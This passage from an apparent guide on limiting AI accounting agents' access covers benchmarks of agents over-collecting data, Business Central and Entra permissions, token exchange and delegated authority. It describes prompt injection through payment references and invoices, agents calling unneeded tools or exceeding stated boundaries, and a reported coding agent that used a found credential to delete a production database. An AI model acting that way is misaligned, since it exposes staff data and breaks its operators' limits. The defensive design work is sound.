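The researchers tested it with four models on the moderate and vague requests. The categories of personal data reached by extra calls fell by 43%, from an average of 2.26 per episode to 1.29. The number of tools called fell less, from 2.28 to 1.68 times the minimum, and the share of necessary calls the agents made fell from 94% to 89%. Most of the benefit came from the third step, removal, which on its own cut the personal data by 36%. Writing justifications without removing anything increased it by 9%, because the models treated their reasons as permission.

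Self-review works less well when the request is vague enough to justify almost anything. Asked for "the latest" on a user's social media, one agent planned five calls and kept four, including the one for account settings. The effect also varied across the seven models, from a 57% reduction in personal data for DeepSeek-v4-Pro to a 26% increase for DeepSeek-v3.

OverAct covers only models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families, so a company that uses GPT, Claude or Gemini can't assume that self-review would give it the same 43%.

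### What different benchmarks count as excess

Two other benchmarks do cover GPT and Claude models, and one also covers Gemini, but they define excess differently. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines the data that tools returned. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines which tools and skills (written guides to one kind of task) an agent chose.

| Benchmark | What counts as excess | Result in the main test |
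|---|---|---|
| OverAct | A call to a tool that the user's literal words don't require | 1.18 to 2.39 times as many tools as needed |
| PrivacyPeek | Personal data in a tool's output beyond a minimum that the researchers had set | 6.8% to 52.0% of cases |
| FORTIS | A skill with more privilege than the task needs, or a tool outside the smallest low-privilege set | Tools outside the set in 43.8% to 61.2% of requests |

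The percentages aren't comparable. An agent that used the right tool but requested every field would pass in OverAct and fail in PrivacyPeek. In one of PrivacyPeek's health cases, the agent could request two laboratory values or the patient's whole record, which also contained a national identity number and a home address. For an accounting agent, PrivacyPeek's definition comes closest to measuring the read scope the agent actually uses, because it counts the data that reach the model's context.

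PrivacyPeek tested ten agents on 1,182 cases. Agents that completed more tasks generally collected more unnecessary data, with exceptions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed about 86% of tasks, but GPT-5.1 collected unnecessary data in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%. PrivacyPeek then tested five of the agents with an added privacy instruction. The rate fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but all five agents still collected unnecessary data at more than half their original rate.

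FORTIS tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it provides less evidence about the effect of instructions. Its skill test didn't tell the models to choose the least-privileged option, and neither test showed them the privilege levels. Its high rates therefore reflect what agents do by default.

ScopeBench, which tests whether agents respect a stated boundary, found violation rates from 13% to 66%. It cautions that every task forced the agent to choose between its goal and the boundary. B's reconciliation seldom creates such a conflict because the agent can usually finish without payroll data, though the unexplained €1,200 would be an exception.

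### What a low failure rate means over a year

Nearly all of B's nightly queries are proper, so none of these percentages can serve as the agent's failure rate. Suppose the agent is far better than the benchmarks suggest and goes outside its instructions in only one query in 10,000. At 400 queries a night (146,000 a year), it would still break the limit about 15 times a year. That might be acceptable if the error were a misread supplier name, but a single payroll query can return every salary in the group.

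Testing can show that the failure rate is low, but not that it is zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean tests, at the usual 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean tests the rate could still be 0.3%, or about 1.2 failures a night. To be equally confident of no more than one failure a year on average, the group would need about 438,000 clean tests, and it would have to start again whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

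Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work. An attacker can find text that the tests never included, and can send B another small payment with a new reference after each failed attempt. PrivacyPeek assumed no malicious user and no prompt injection, and OverAct used ordinary requests, so their results don't measure how well a model's restraint withstands an attack.

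### What instructions add inside the permitted scope

Instructions are still useful for limits that permissions handle badly. B's agent has permission to read B's whole ledger, which may go back ten years, but on a given night it needs only the entries around the dates in the bank file. PrivacyPeek counts loading a full history for a one-day task as excess, but most database roles would allow it. An administrator could limit the permission to a rolling range of dates, but that would hinder the agent whenever it had to trace an old, unmatched payment.

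An instruction can handle this easily, for example by telling the agent to request only the date, amount and description of entries within a week of the bank file's dates, and to look further back only for a payment it can't match. The models in OverAct followed precise requests of this kind almost perfectly. The instruction also keeps unnecessary descriptions, some of which may name people, out of the agent's context and logs. If the model doesn't follow the instruction, it reads some old entries from B's own ledger, which it already had permission to see.

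## The case for giving the agent its own narrow service principal

An administrator can give B's reconciliation agent its own service principal, with permissions for B's books only and no read access to `payroll_line`. It then matters much less whether the model follows an instruction to stay out of payroll.

Microsoft and Amazon Web Services recommend dedicated identities, partly because these make mistakes easier to investigate and stop. Suppose B's agent shares a login with the group's reporting tool, which has to read data from all three companies. If a program opens A's payroll, the log shows only the shared login. Investigators can't tell which program was responsible, and the administrator can't shut out the agent without also stopping the group's reports. Microsoft advises giving each agent an identity with a written purpose and a named owner, and logging the role it used, the records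 it reached and any user it was acting for.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends combining several limits. The program's role sets the broad limit, and temporary credentials narrow it for each task. A permission boundary caps the role's permissions, even if someone later attaches a broader policy. AWS also warns against answering every access error by granting the missing permission, because the extra permissions accumulate. These controls cover AWS's own services, so an accounting system that runs elsewhere must still enforce its own limits on which companies and records the program can access.

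### Setting up an identity for B

Suppose the group uses Business Central, with A, B and C as three companies in one environment. The agent signs in without a user, so each request runs with the permissions of the application's own account, as Microsoft's *Using OAuth to Authorize Business Central Web Services (OData and SOAP)* explains. The administrator sets up that account partly in Entra and partly in Business Central:

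1. Register the program in Entra. Restrict it to the group's own directory and give it a recognizable name, such as `Agent-B-Reconciliation`.
2. Add a credential. Microsoft's Business Central instructions use a client secret with a duration that the administrator chooses. For agents in production, Microsoft prefers a certificate, replaced at least once a year, or a managed identity, which needs no stored secret.
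3. Grant the program `API.ReadWrite.All` and consent to it. The instructions also add `Automation.ReadWrite.All`, but that permission is for setting up companies, and the reconciliation agent can do without it.
4. Open the Microsoft Entra applications page in Business Central, create an entry with the program's client ID, and enable it. The description can record the agent's owner and purpose.
5. Create a permission set for this agent alone.
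6. Assign the set to the agent with B in the Company field, since a blank field would cover A and C as well.
7. Check the result on the Effective Permissions page, which shows the source of each permission and any filter on it.

In step 3, the administrator might prefer a read-only permission. Centage, which makes budgeting software, tells customers to grant `API.Read.All` in its guide *Service-to-Service Authentication*. Microsoft's instructions don't list that permission, so the administrator should check that it is available and works. The permission would suit an agent that only reads, but B's agent also has to create drafts.

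The permission set from step 5 could look like this:

| Business Central table | What it holds | Agent's permission |
|---|---|---|
| G/L Entry | Posted ledger lines | Read |
| Gen. Journal Line | Unposted journal lines | Read and insert |
| Vendor | Supplier records | Indirect read |
| Vendor Bank Account | Suppliers' account numbers | None |
| Bank Account | B's own account numbers | None |
| Employee | Staff records | None |
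| Tables from a payroll add-on | Pay | None |

The agent also needs permission to run the pages it uses to read and create these records. It doesn't need permission to run the posting routine. If someone granted that by mistake, posting should still fail, because the routine has to add lines to G/L Entry, which the agent can only read.

Direct read permission on the Vendor table would expose addresses and telephone numbers as well as names, because Business Central's permissions apply to a whole table. Indirect permission avoids this by letting an identity use a table only through another object, such as a page, that has full access. A developer can build a page with just the supplier's number and name, and the administrator can let the agent run that page and no other page on the table. *Dynamics 365 Business Central*, 1Password's guide to connecting its software manager, similarly has administrators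 create a small permission set that grants read access to one named table.

An administrator who doesn't know which tables a task touches can use Business Central's recorder, which logs the permissions involved while a person performs the task. The recording is only a starting point, because it includes every page the person happened to open and may miss objects that only the agent's interface uses.

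An administrator can also start from a broad, ready-made permission set and exclude parts of it. Microsoft explains that Business Central adds up the included permissions and then removes the excluded ones. However, an exclusion affects only the set that contains it, so the agent could read employee records if an administrator later assigned it a second set that included them. Giving the agent one short set avoids this problem. That set should belong only to the agent, because a change to a shared set affects everyone who has it.

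### Adding filters, an owner and a way to stop the agent

The administrator can narrow the agent's access further with a security filter, which limits an identity to certain records in a table. If B's cash accounts have numbers from 1000 to 1099, the filter `1000..1099` on the account number would hide the rest of B's ledger. A filter can use ranges and operators but not wildcards, and can be at most 200 characters long.

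A filter can make the agent's totals wrong without warning. Suppose B has €80,000 in account 1010 and €15,000 in account 1020, and a filter allows only the first. A calculated total over both accounts would then show €80,000 instead of €95,000. Microsoft says earlier versions of Business Central gave an error in this situation.

Microsoft's documentation describes two other ways a filter may fail to restrict an identity. If several permission sets cover the same table, the least restrictive filter applies. Pages apply security filters by default, but a developer can write code that ignores them, and the administrator who set the filter gets no notice. With A, B and C set up as separate companies, a failed filter would expose more of B's ledger. If the group had instead put all three into one Business Central company and told them apart by a label, the filter would be the only barrier between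 their books.

The agent also needs people responsible for it. For agent identities, Microsoft distinguishes between a technical owner and a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose. B's accountant would be a sensible sponsor, since she knows whether the reconciliation still needs the access. Microsoft recommends that sponsors confirm that need every six to twelve months.

An administrator can stop the agent by disabling its entry in Business Central and deleting its credential in Entra. Deleting the credential prevents new tokens from being issued, but an existing token may keep working until it expires. Microsoft advises teams to practise shutting agents down, and the practice should include a request with an unexpired token.

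### Blueprints and inherited permissions

This setup uses an ordinary application registration because Microsoft's Business Central instructions do. For agents in general, Microsoft recommends Entra Agent ID instead, a system for managing agents' identities. It became generally available on May 1, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*. Microsoft's *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* (2026) announced a public preview that connects Entra Agent ID to Dataverse, the database behind Power Platform, and gives agents their own security roles there. The preview doesn't cover Business Central, so a group that wanted to use an agent identity there would have to test it first.

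In Entra Agent ID, administrators create agent identities from a template called a blueprint. An agent identity has its own permissions but relies on the blueprint's credentials. To sign in as B's agent, a program uses the blueprint's credential to get a token naming that agent. It then exchanges this token for a second one, issued to the agent itself, that it can present to the target system.

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can sign in as any of its agent identities, and one blueprint can have up to 250 of them in each organization's directory. But sharing a blueprint helps in an emergency, because disabling it blocks all its agents at once.

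Blueprints can also give an agent permissions nobody intended it to have. Suppose the group creates the agents for A, B and C from one blueprint, and A's agent later needs to use a separate payroll service. An administrator grants the permission to the blueprint's own directory entry. If the blueprint's settings let agents inherit permissions for that service, B's and C's agents receive it too, as will any agent later created from the blueprint.

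An administrator looking at B's agent may not see the change. Microsoft says that inherited permissions are visible only in the token, not on the agent identity in the Entra admin centre or through Microsoft Graph, its interface for reading the directory. Semperis, an identity-security company, found that a beta version of Graph did expose them but the standard version didn't. An audit tool built on the standard version could therefore report that B's agent had no payroll access when it did.

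The effect depends on the system that receives the token. In Business Central, its permission sets would still limit which books the three agents could read. A payroll service that checked only the permission in the token would give all three access.

To prevent this, an administrator can grant a permission directly to one agent identity or turn off inheritance for sensitive services. Agents with different duties can also have different blueprints. Microsoft advises starting with a short list of named scopes for inherited permissions, but its explanation of inheritance describes only two settings, all and none.

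An agent's identity can also change between testing and production. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity. Microsoft says that publishing an agent gives it a separate identity, without the old roles. If B's agent stopped working after publication, a hurried administrator might give the new identity all the shared identity's permissions, including those that only the other test agents needed.

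### How finely accounting products divide access

Other accounting products offer different controls. The table shows how far an administrator can narrow a program's access in six of them.

| Product | By company | By record type | By row | Payroll | Suppliers' bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Central | Yes, when assigning a permission set | Yes, by table | Yes, with security filters | Usually in an add-on's own tables | Own table |
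| Dynamics 365 Finance | Yes, when assigning a role | Yes, through the role's privileges | Yes, with data security policies | Separate privileges | Own table and privileges |
| SAP S/4HANA | Yes, by company code | Yes, with authorization objects | Partly, for example by groups of accounts | Separate HR authorizations | Part of the supplier's master data |
| NetSuite | Yes, by subsidiary | Yes, with levels from view to full | Partly, for example by department | Separate permissions | Depends on the record that holds them |
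| Xero | Yes, by connecting one organisation | Partly, by OAuth scope | No | Separate scopes | Part of the contact record |
| QuickBooks Online | Yes, by authorizing one company | No, one scope covers the accounting records | No | Employee records fall within the accounting scope | No separate scope |

The entries for SAP, NetSuite, Xero and QuickBooks describe established features. Vendors revise their scopes and roles, so an administrator should check the current settings before relying on them.

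The four larger products, including Business Central, generally separate permission to use the interface from permission to read particular records. In NetSuite, for example, the OAuth scope lets a program use a whole programming interface, while the role determines which subsidiaries and record types it can reach. An administrator can therefore give the agent a narrow role even though the scope is broad. Dynamics 365 Finance also lets administrators approve which agent platforms can connect to its MCP server, according to ERP Today's *Microsoft Gives AI Agents a Governed Path into Dynamics 365 ERP*. This approval doesn't limit which records a connected platform can read.

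Xero and QuickBooks are simpler because each company usually has its own set of books, which an administrator connects separately. One Xero token can cover several organisations if a user has connected them all to the same program, so B's agent should be connected only to B. Xero's custom connections, which are for programs that run without a user, each cover a single organisation.

### When the OAuth scope is too broad

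The agent may not need a broad scope. In Xero, suppliers are stored as contacts, and a contact record can include a bank account number. An agent with the scope for reading contacts could get a supplier's account number when it needed only the name. But Xero's bank transactions already include the contact's name, so the agent may be able to match payments without that scope.

QuickBooks gives an administrator less choice because its single accounting scope allows both reading and writing and includes employee records. The group could put its own small service between the agent and QuickBooks. The service would hold the QuickBooks token, and the agent would be allowed to use only the service. When the agent asked for B's cash entries, the service would fetch them, remove the fields the agent didn't need and return the rest.

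Entra can control access to such a service. *Secure a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server with Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains how a company can define its own narrow scopes for agents that act for users, and app roles for agents that sign in as themselves. The group might create an app role called `B.Ledger.Read` and have the service check for it on every call. This protects the payroll data only if the agent can't obtain the QuickBooks token and the service doesn't offer a general query that returns everything.

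A scheduled export is simpler. Shortly before two o'clock, an ordinary program could copy the dates, amounts and descriptions of B's recent cash entries to a file, which the agent would read instead of connecting to QuickBooks. The accountant would enter the corrections herself. This makes the agent less convenient, but it may be the better choice for a small company that doesn't want to maintain a service.

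### Separate identities for drafting and posting

If the group later automates the posting that B's accountant now does, it should create another identity for that work. Agentic CPA proposes such a split for Business Central, with an "entry bot" and a "posting bot". The two appear as separate actors in the audit trail, and anyone who steals the entry bot's token can't use it to post.

The two identities are useful only if different programs control them. In Agentic CPA's design, a coordinating agent receives the tokens for both at the start of the task. A hidden instruction in an invoice could therefore cause the coordinator to create a false entry with one token and post it with the other. The audit trail would show two names even though the same agent had created and posted the entry.

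A posting program would be safer if it didn't take its instructions from the drafting agent. It could post only drafts the accountant had approved, or apply a fixed rule, such as a €50 limit on bank charges. It could be an ordinary program with no language model. The drafting agent should not be able to approve its own work or change the €50 limit.

### Granting permissions for one task at a time

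The permissions described so far are standing permissions, which remain in place between runs. The group could instead grant access at two o'clock and withdraw it when the reconciliation finishes. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity and giving it extra permissions only while a task needs them. On AWS, administrators can issue credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, with a policy limiting them to one task.

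If the reconciliation takes 20 minutes, withdrawing access afterwards means the identity can read B's books for only about 1.4% of the day. That makes a stolen credential less useful, unless the thief can also request access. Withdrawing access does little against a hidden instruction in a payment reference, because the agent reads the reference during those 20 minutes, so the permissions still have to exclude payroll.

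Temporary access is more useful for exceptions. Suppose B's accountant wants the agent to investigate the missing €1,200 in wages. Ten minutes' access to the whole payroll table would let the agent read everybody's salary. A better grant would cover only the returned payment, or at least only the employee concerned, and expire when the agent had finished. Entra can manage part of this through access packages, which give an agent permissions for a limited time after someone approves the request. These packages cover Entra roles, group memberships and OAuth permissions, but not permission sets assigned directly inside Business Central, which an administrator would still have to change there.

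Some systems set an agent's limits according to its task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that checks every tool call against a policy before allowing it. A policy for B's reconciliation could allow the tool `read_ledger` only when its `entity` field contained "B". An ordinary program checks the rule, so the agent can't override it with a persuasive argument. In the first version of the paper, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, from about 41% to about 2%, and the agents could still do most of their work.

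Progent's main drawback is that somebody has to write the policies. The researchers also had a language model write them from the user's request, which saves work but brings back some of the uncertainty of relying on a model's judgement. A person could write the rule once for a reconciliation that is the same every night.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from the permissions an application already offers. The system works out which of them a task's tool calls need, chooses a small set that covers those needs, and asks the user to approve it, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera. In tests on invented requests based on ten real applications, it made agents only 1% to 6% slower than they were with ordinary tool use.

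That delay would hardly matter at night, but nobody would be there to approve a permission request. MiniScope also can't create a permission that the vendor doesn't offer, and in QuickBooks the smallest scope that covers B's ledger also covers employee records. MiniScope seems better suited to an assistant for finance staff, whose tasks vary and who can respond to a permission request.

### Letting B's agent see a few of A's records

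The nightly reconciliation doesn't need A's records, but intercompany reconciliation does. Suppose A charges B €40,000 for management services in September, and B records only €38,500. At the end of the month, the group has to account for the €1,500 difference before it can combine the two companies' accounts. B's agent can see B's entry but not the invoice lines in A's ledger that would explain it.

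An administrator could give the agent access to all of A's ledger, but it would then see A's dealings with every customer and supplier. In Business Central, the administrator could instead assign a second permission set, limited to company A and filtered to the account where A records what B owes. If A used the same account for amounts owed by C, the filter would also need a field that identifies the other company. The administrator should test the sets together because the least restrictive filter applies. An unfiltered set that accidentally covered all companies would give the agent access to the rest of A's ledger.

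The monthly intercompany task should have its own identity, because the nightly agent would otherwise keep its access to A's records for the other 29 days. The group could enable the separate identity only at the end of each month.

Alternatively, A's accountant, or a program with access to A's books, could export the dates, amounts and invoice numbers of A's September charges to B. B's agent would receive only those details and wouldn't need the cross-company permission. This is probably the better method for a monthly reconciliation, because a mistake in a filter can't expose the rest of A's ledger. If the two companies traded hundreds of times a day, constant exports might become a nuisance and the filtered permission set would be more practical.

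### Managing many identities

A common objection is that separate identities create too much work. A group of three companies would need six identities if each company had one agent for nightly reconciliation and another for intercompany work. Each identity needs an owner and a credential, and somebody has to remove it when the task ends. Among the Silverfort customers examined for *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, slightly more than half used agent identities, and nearly half of those had over 100. Silverfort sells identity-security software, and its customers may not be typical.

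A company can manage six identities with a naming convention and a regular review. A company with hundreds would need blueprints or similar templates, which create a risk that agents will share credentials and inherit permissions. It might reasonably group agents that have the same task and access under one blueprint and keep payroll agents under a separate one.

Common standards for agent identities may eventually reduce some of the work. In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposed a project on using existing standards such as OAuth to identify agents, authorize them and record their actions. The paper asked for comments and set no requirements, so a company can't yet cite it as proof that its setup is adequate.

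Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. One role might let an agent read open invoices and supplier names, while another lets it send email. Together they would let a deceived agent write to suppliers about real invoices. Reviewing each role separately would miss this, and the number of combinations grows quickly, since ten roles make 45 pairs. It is more practical to list everything one identity can do across all its systems and ask what an attacker could do with the whole list.

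### People who can take over the identity

The agent's limits also depend on who administers them. Someone who can change its permission set can give it access to payroll, and someone who can add a credential to its service principal, such as an owner, can sign in as the agent.

Compass Security, a security-testing company, tested who could perform administrative actions on Entra's agent identities. Blueprint owners could perform every action it tested on their blueprints, including adding credentials, and so could people with the AI Administrator or Agent ID Administrator role. Sponsors had almost no technical control, so sponsorship suits B's accountant. In 2026, Silverfort also found that people with the Agent ID Administrator role could take over service principals unrelated to agents. Microsoft had fully rolled out a fix by April 9.

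Entra blocks some powerful permissions for agents, but the administrator still has to choose an agent's permissions carefully. When Compass Security tried to give an agent identity 1,041 permissions, Entra refused 97 and allowed the rest, including several that Compass considered dangerous. Microsoft's list of roles that an agent can hold includes Dynamics 365 Business Central Administrator, which B's agent doesn't need.

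The group can reduce the risk by having few owners and sending an alert whenever somebody adds a credential or changes the agent's permissions. The alert should go to someone other than the person who can make the change. An administrator could still misuse the identity, but could probably also give a personal account access to payroll. Narrow permissions mainly protect the group from the agent's mistakes and from outsiders who influence it.

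## The case for limiting the agent by the user's authority

A narrow service principal suits the nightly agent, but an assistant that answers questions from the whole finance team needs wider access. Suppose the group gives such an assistant a service principal that can read all three ledgers, because somebody may ask about any of them. B's accountant, who can't open C's books, asks which customers owe the most. If the accounting system checks only the assistant's permissions, the answer may include C's customers.

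Under delegated access, the agent's answer should contain nothing that the person asking couldn't have opened directly. An article from Wing Security in The Hacker News describes the kind of leak this is meant to prevent. A new employee with deliberately limited permissions asks a shared marketing agent why customers are leaving, and gets detailed records about individual customers that he could never have opened himself. The article doesn't name the company, and the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

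### The intersection rule

Under delegated access, an agent can read a record only if the user may read it, the agent may read it, and the resource makes it available. The resource here is the accounting system, or whatever part of it agents can reach. In set notation:

readable records = user ∩ agent ∩ resource

Suppose an accountant keeps the books of two companies, A and B. She uses an agent limited to B's ledger and supplier names, through an interface that provides ledgers and supplier names but no payroll or bank details.

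| Record | The accountant may read it | The agent may read it | The interface offers it | The agent can read it for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's ledger | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B's ledger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C's ledger | No | No | Yes | No |
| B's supplier names | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's suppliers' bank accounts | Yes | No | No | No |
| B's payroll | No | No | No | No |

She can still open A's ledger on her own screen, but not through this agent. If C's accountant, who can read only C's records, uses the same agent, his permissions and the agent's don't overlap, so he gets nothing. If only the agent's permissions applied, he could read B's whole ledger.

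The software has to apply the rule to each combination of company and record type. Suppose a user may read company A's payroll and company B's ledger. A program that checked company and record type separately would wrongly show her B's payroll, because she has some access to B and some access to payroll.

Business Central applies the rule to agents built with its AI development toolkit, which is intended for experiments. According to Microsoft, a task that a user schedules runs with the permissions that the user and the agent share. Drupal is a system for running websites, and its *AI Agent User Permissions* (2025) describes a similar rule, under which a tool runs only if both the agent and the user calling it have permission to use it.

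### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers had given the compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, permission to write to files in a certain directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them chose the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing records were lost.

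Hardy blamed the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources". It had the user's authority and its own, and couldn't tell the operating system which to use for a particular file. The shared finance assistant is in the same position when it uses its own access to C's ledger to answer B's accountant. This can happen even if she intends no harm and doesn't know that the assistant can access C's records. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) also applies Hardy's account to AI agents and predicts that they will create many more confused deputies.

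Tymshare's engineers added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write its output using only that capability. An access token issued for one user's request is a rough equivalent, although it usually covers a whole class of records.

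The intersection rule would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, since ordinary users weren't supposed to write to the statistics file either. A finance agent similarly needs things like a log that its users can't edit. The program that runs the agent can write the log under a separate identity that the agent never uses for queries.

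### How token exchange identifies the user and the agent

To apply the intersection rule, the accounting system has to identify the user making the request. It should use a signed token from a trusted service, which is much harder to alter than a name the model enters in a tool's input. A hidden instruction could cause the model to enter someone else's name.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defined a standard way to get such a token, also known by its number, RFC 8693. For the finance assistant it could work like this:

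1. B's accountant signs in, and the assistant's program receives a token that identifies her.
2. The program sends this token to the authorization server, the service that issues access tokens. Her token is the `subject_token`. The program can add an `actor_token` that identifies the agent, and it specifies the system and the scopes it wants.
3. The authorization server validates the tokens, applies its policy and issues a new access token.
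4. The program presents the new token to the accounting system.

The new token might contain these claims, which are statements that the accounting system can read:

```json
{
  "sub": "accountant-b@group.example",
  "act": { "sub": "finance-assistant" },
  "client_id": "finance-assistant-app",
  "scope": "ledger.read"
}
```

Here `sub` identifies the user, `act` the agent acting for her, and `client_id` the program that requested the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, keeps the agent and the program separate because a program's registration doesn't necessarily show which agent acted. If the program sends only the user's token, the accounting system can't distinguish the agent from the user, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The system then can't apply the agent's narrower limits.

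The user's permissions can be checked at step 3 or step 4, but the standard doesn't guarantee either check. The authorization server's policy determines what it issues. One server might refuse `payroll.read` because the accountant isn't entitled to it, while another might grant it to any approved program that requests it. Even a correct `ledger.read` scope doesn't specify which companies she may see, so the accounting system still has to look up her permissions. The optional `may_act` claim can help the server determine whether a particular agent may act for her, but not which records she may open.

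Token exchange can also lose a limit when the assistant passes the job to a second agent. The new token can record both agents, but under the standard, the receiving system must consider only the user and the current agent when it decides on access. If the original assistant was limited to B's books, that limit wouldn't apply to the second agent unless the authorization server had built it into the new token. Cancelling the accountant's token also doesn't necessarily cancel the assistant's, because the exchange doesn't closely link the two.

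### How Cross-App Access works

Cross-App Access extends token exchange to systems run by different organizations. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft that has not yet become a standard, describes it. It could suit a group whose accounting software comes from an outside vendor with its own authorization server. Both the assistant and the vendor would have to trust the group's identity provider, the service through which staff sign in.

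When the accountant signs in, the assistant's program receives an identity token for her. It exchanges this token at the identity provider for a short-lived signed grant called an ID-JAG. The program then presents the ID-JAG to the vendor's authorization server, which issues the access token for the accounting system.

The identity provider applies an administrator's policy, and the vendor's authorization server applies its own. Either can reduce the scopes or refuse the request. As with ordinary token exchange, those policies determine whether the scopes are compared with the accountant's entitlements. Parecki and colleagues also make the `act` claim optional and don't define how to validate a token for the agent, so a product could follow the draft and still issue tokens that identify only the user.

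| Flow | Whom the token identifies | Possible checks on the user's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Client credentials, as in the nightly run | The agent | None, because there is no user |
| Token exchange with the user's token only | The user | Authorization server's policy; accounting system's own lookup |
| Token exchange with tokens for both | The user and the agent, if policy allows | The same |
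| Cross-App Access | The user, and the agent if the product adds it | Identity provider's policy; vendor's authorization server; accounting system's own lookup |

In the draft's examples, the ID-JAG lasts between one minute and about 17 minutes, but the access token lasts a day. The accountant could change jobs before the token expires, so the last check in the table matters even when the first two work.

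### Okta's salary test

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) reports a test on a finance server with three scopes, one each for reading one's own salary, reading everyone's, and changing anyone's. Okta, which sells identity software, set up the same agent in two ways. The first version was registered as a service app, like an ordinary program, and used token exchange to act for the user. The second had its own agent identity and used Cross-App Access. Three users with different entitlements made the same three requests through each version.

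| User and entitlement | Scopes requested | Service app | Agent identity with Cross-App Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, an engineer: own salary | Own salary | Issued | Issued |
| Charlie | Own and everyone's | Issued | Refused |
| Charlie | Own, everyone's and change | Issued | Refused |
| Alice, a pay planner: own and everyone's | Own salary | Issued | Issued |
| Alice | Own and everyone's | Issued | Issued |
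| Alice | Own, everyone's and change | Issued | Refused |
| Bob, the finance chief: all three | Each of the three combinations | Issued | Issued |

The service app received three tokens that exceeded the user's entitlement. One would have allowed an engineer's agent to change the whole company's pay. The other version refused all three.

The tokens Okta published suggest that policy produced this result, although Okta attributes it to giving the agent its own identity. The service app's excessive tokens still had Charlie's address in `sub`, so a finance server that looked up his permissions could have refused to return other people's salaries. In the Cross-App Access version, the identity provider also put the excessive scopes into Charlie's ID-JAG. The refusal came only at the next exchange, with the message "Policy evaluation failed for this request".

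A support article from Okta explains why the service app had no such check. During on-behalf-of token exchange, Okta's product ignores any condition in its access rules that depends on the user or the user's group, so an administrator couldn't have set the exchange to refuse Charlie and accept Bob. Okta's *Set up OAuth 2.0 On-Behalf-Of Token Exchange* describes the method as a way to retain the user's context, but the exchange retained Charlie's name without applying the limits on his authority.

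That is a limitation of Okta's product. Under RFC 8693, an authorization server can be set to check the user's entitlement before it issues a token, so a company could get the same refusals without Cross-App Access. Okta's *Create access policies* also shows that a rule can allow any user of an app to receive any scope, and Charlie's request would probably have succeeded under such a rule in either version. Okta sells the design that won, so a buyer should repeat the test with its own policies.

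The refusals were also stricter than the intersection rule. Charlie was entitled to one of the scopes he requested, the one for his own salary, but he received no token. The Cross-App Access draft would have allowed a token with fewer scopes. An assistant that routinely asked for every scope could therefore fail on ordinary questions, so its program should request only the scopes each question needs.

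### When no user is present

Delegated access works poorly for the nightly reconciliation because nobody is signed in at two in the morning. In *Allow agents to have permissions, user or a role*, marcus_johansson raised this problem for Drupal, where scheduled agents run as an anonymous user and may lack the permissions they need. Microsoft recommends delegated permissions for agents that act for a user. For agents that run on their own, it recommends application permissions, used sparingly.

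A company can run an agent on a person's authority while that person is away. Token exchange and the Cross-App Access draft both allow for a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that lets a program get new tokens without another sign-in. The group could store one for B's accountant and use it for the nightly run, but the run might then stop when she left the company, and the log would attribute hundreds of queries to her that she never made. The stored token would also be worth stealing. Okta describes an incident at PocketOS in which an AI coding agent found a long-lived credential with excessive permissions and used it to delete a production database.

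Business Central's toolkit uses the permissions of the person who scheduled the task, and Microsoft says the agent can never exceed them. This is a real limit if B's accountant schedules the reconciliation, but less of one if the finance director does, because the director's permissions may cover every company and the payroll.

For a fixed nightly task, a narrow service principal is simpler than limiting the agent by a user's authority. The user's authority becomes relevant in the morning, when people open the drafts. The overnight checks applied only to the agent, so the accounting system should show the drafts only to staff who may read B's ledger. Answers that an assistant saves and reuses need the same check. If the assistant saved C's customer list while helping C's accountant, it could repeat the list to B's accountant even if the system checked her next database query.

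### When the user can read too much

People also keep permissions they no longer need. Suppose B's accountant filled in for a payroll clerk two years ago and nobody removed her access to `payroll_line`. She may have forgotten about it, but an agent limited only by her authority could still open the table, by mistake or because of an instruction hidden in a payment reference. marcus_johansson made a similar point about Drupal, saying that an agent with all of the user's permissions and broad, general tools is a useful target for prompt injection.

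Removing old permissions would help, but some people need wide access for their work. WorkOS, which sells identity software, gives the example of an engineer who needs full access to live systems. An agent limited only by the engineer's authority has the same access, and a misunderstood request could cause serious damage. Similarly, the finance director's right to see every salary doesn't mean that an assistant should load them into its context and send them to whichever company hosts the model.

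The agent therefore also needs its own limits. ServiceNow, which makes software for business workflows, offers role masking for agents that run as the user. It restricts the agent to some of the user's roles. In the invented group, the equivalent would be to exclude `payroll_line` and `vendor_bank_account` from the assistant's permissions no matter who is using it, including the finance director.

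### What delegated access adds to a narrow service principal

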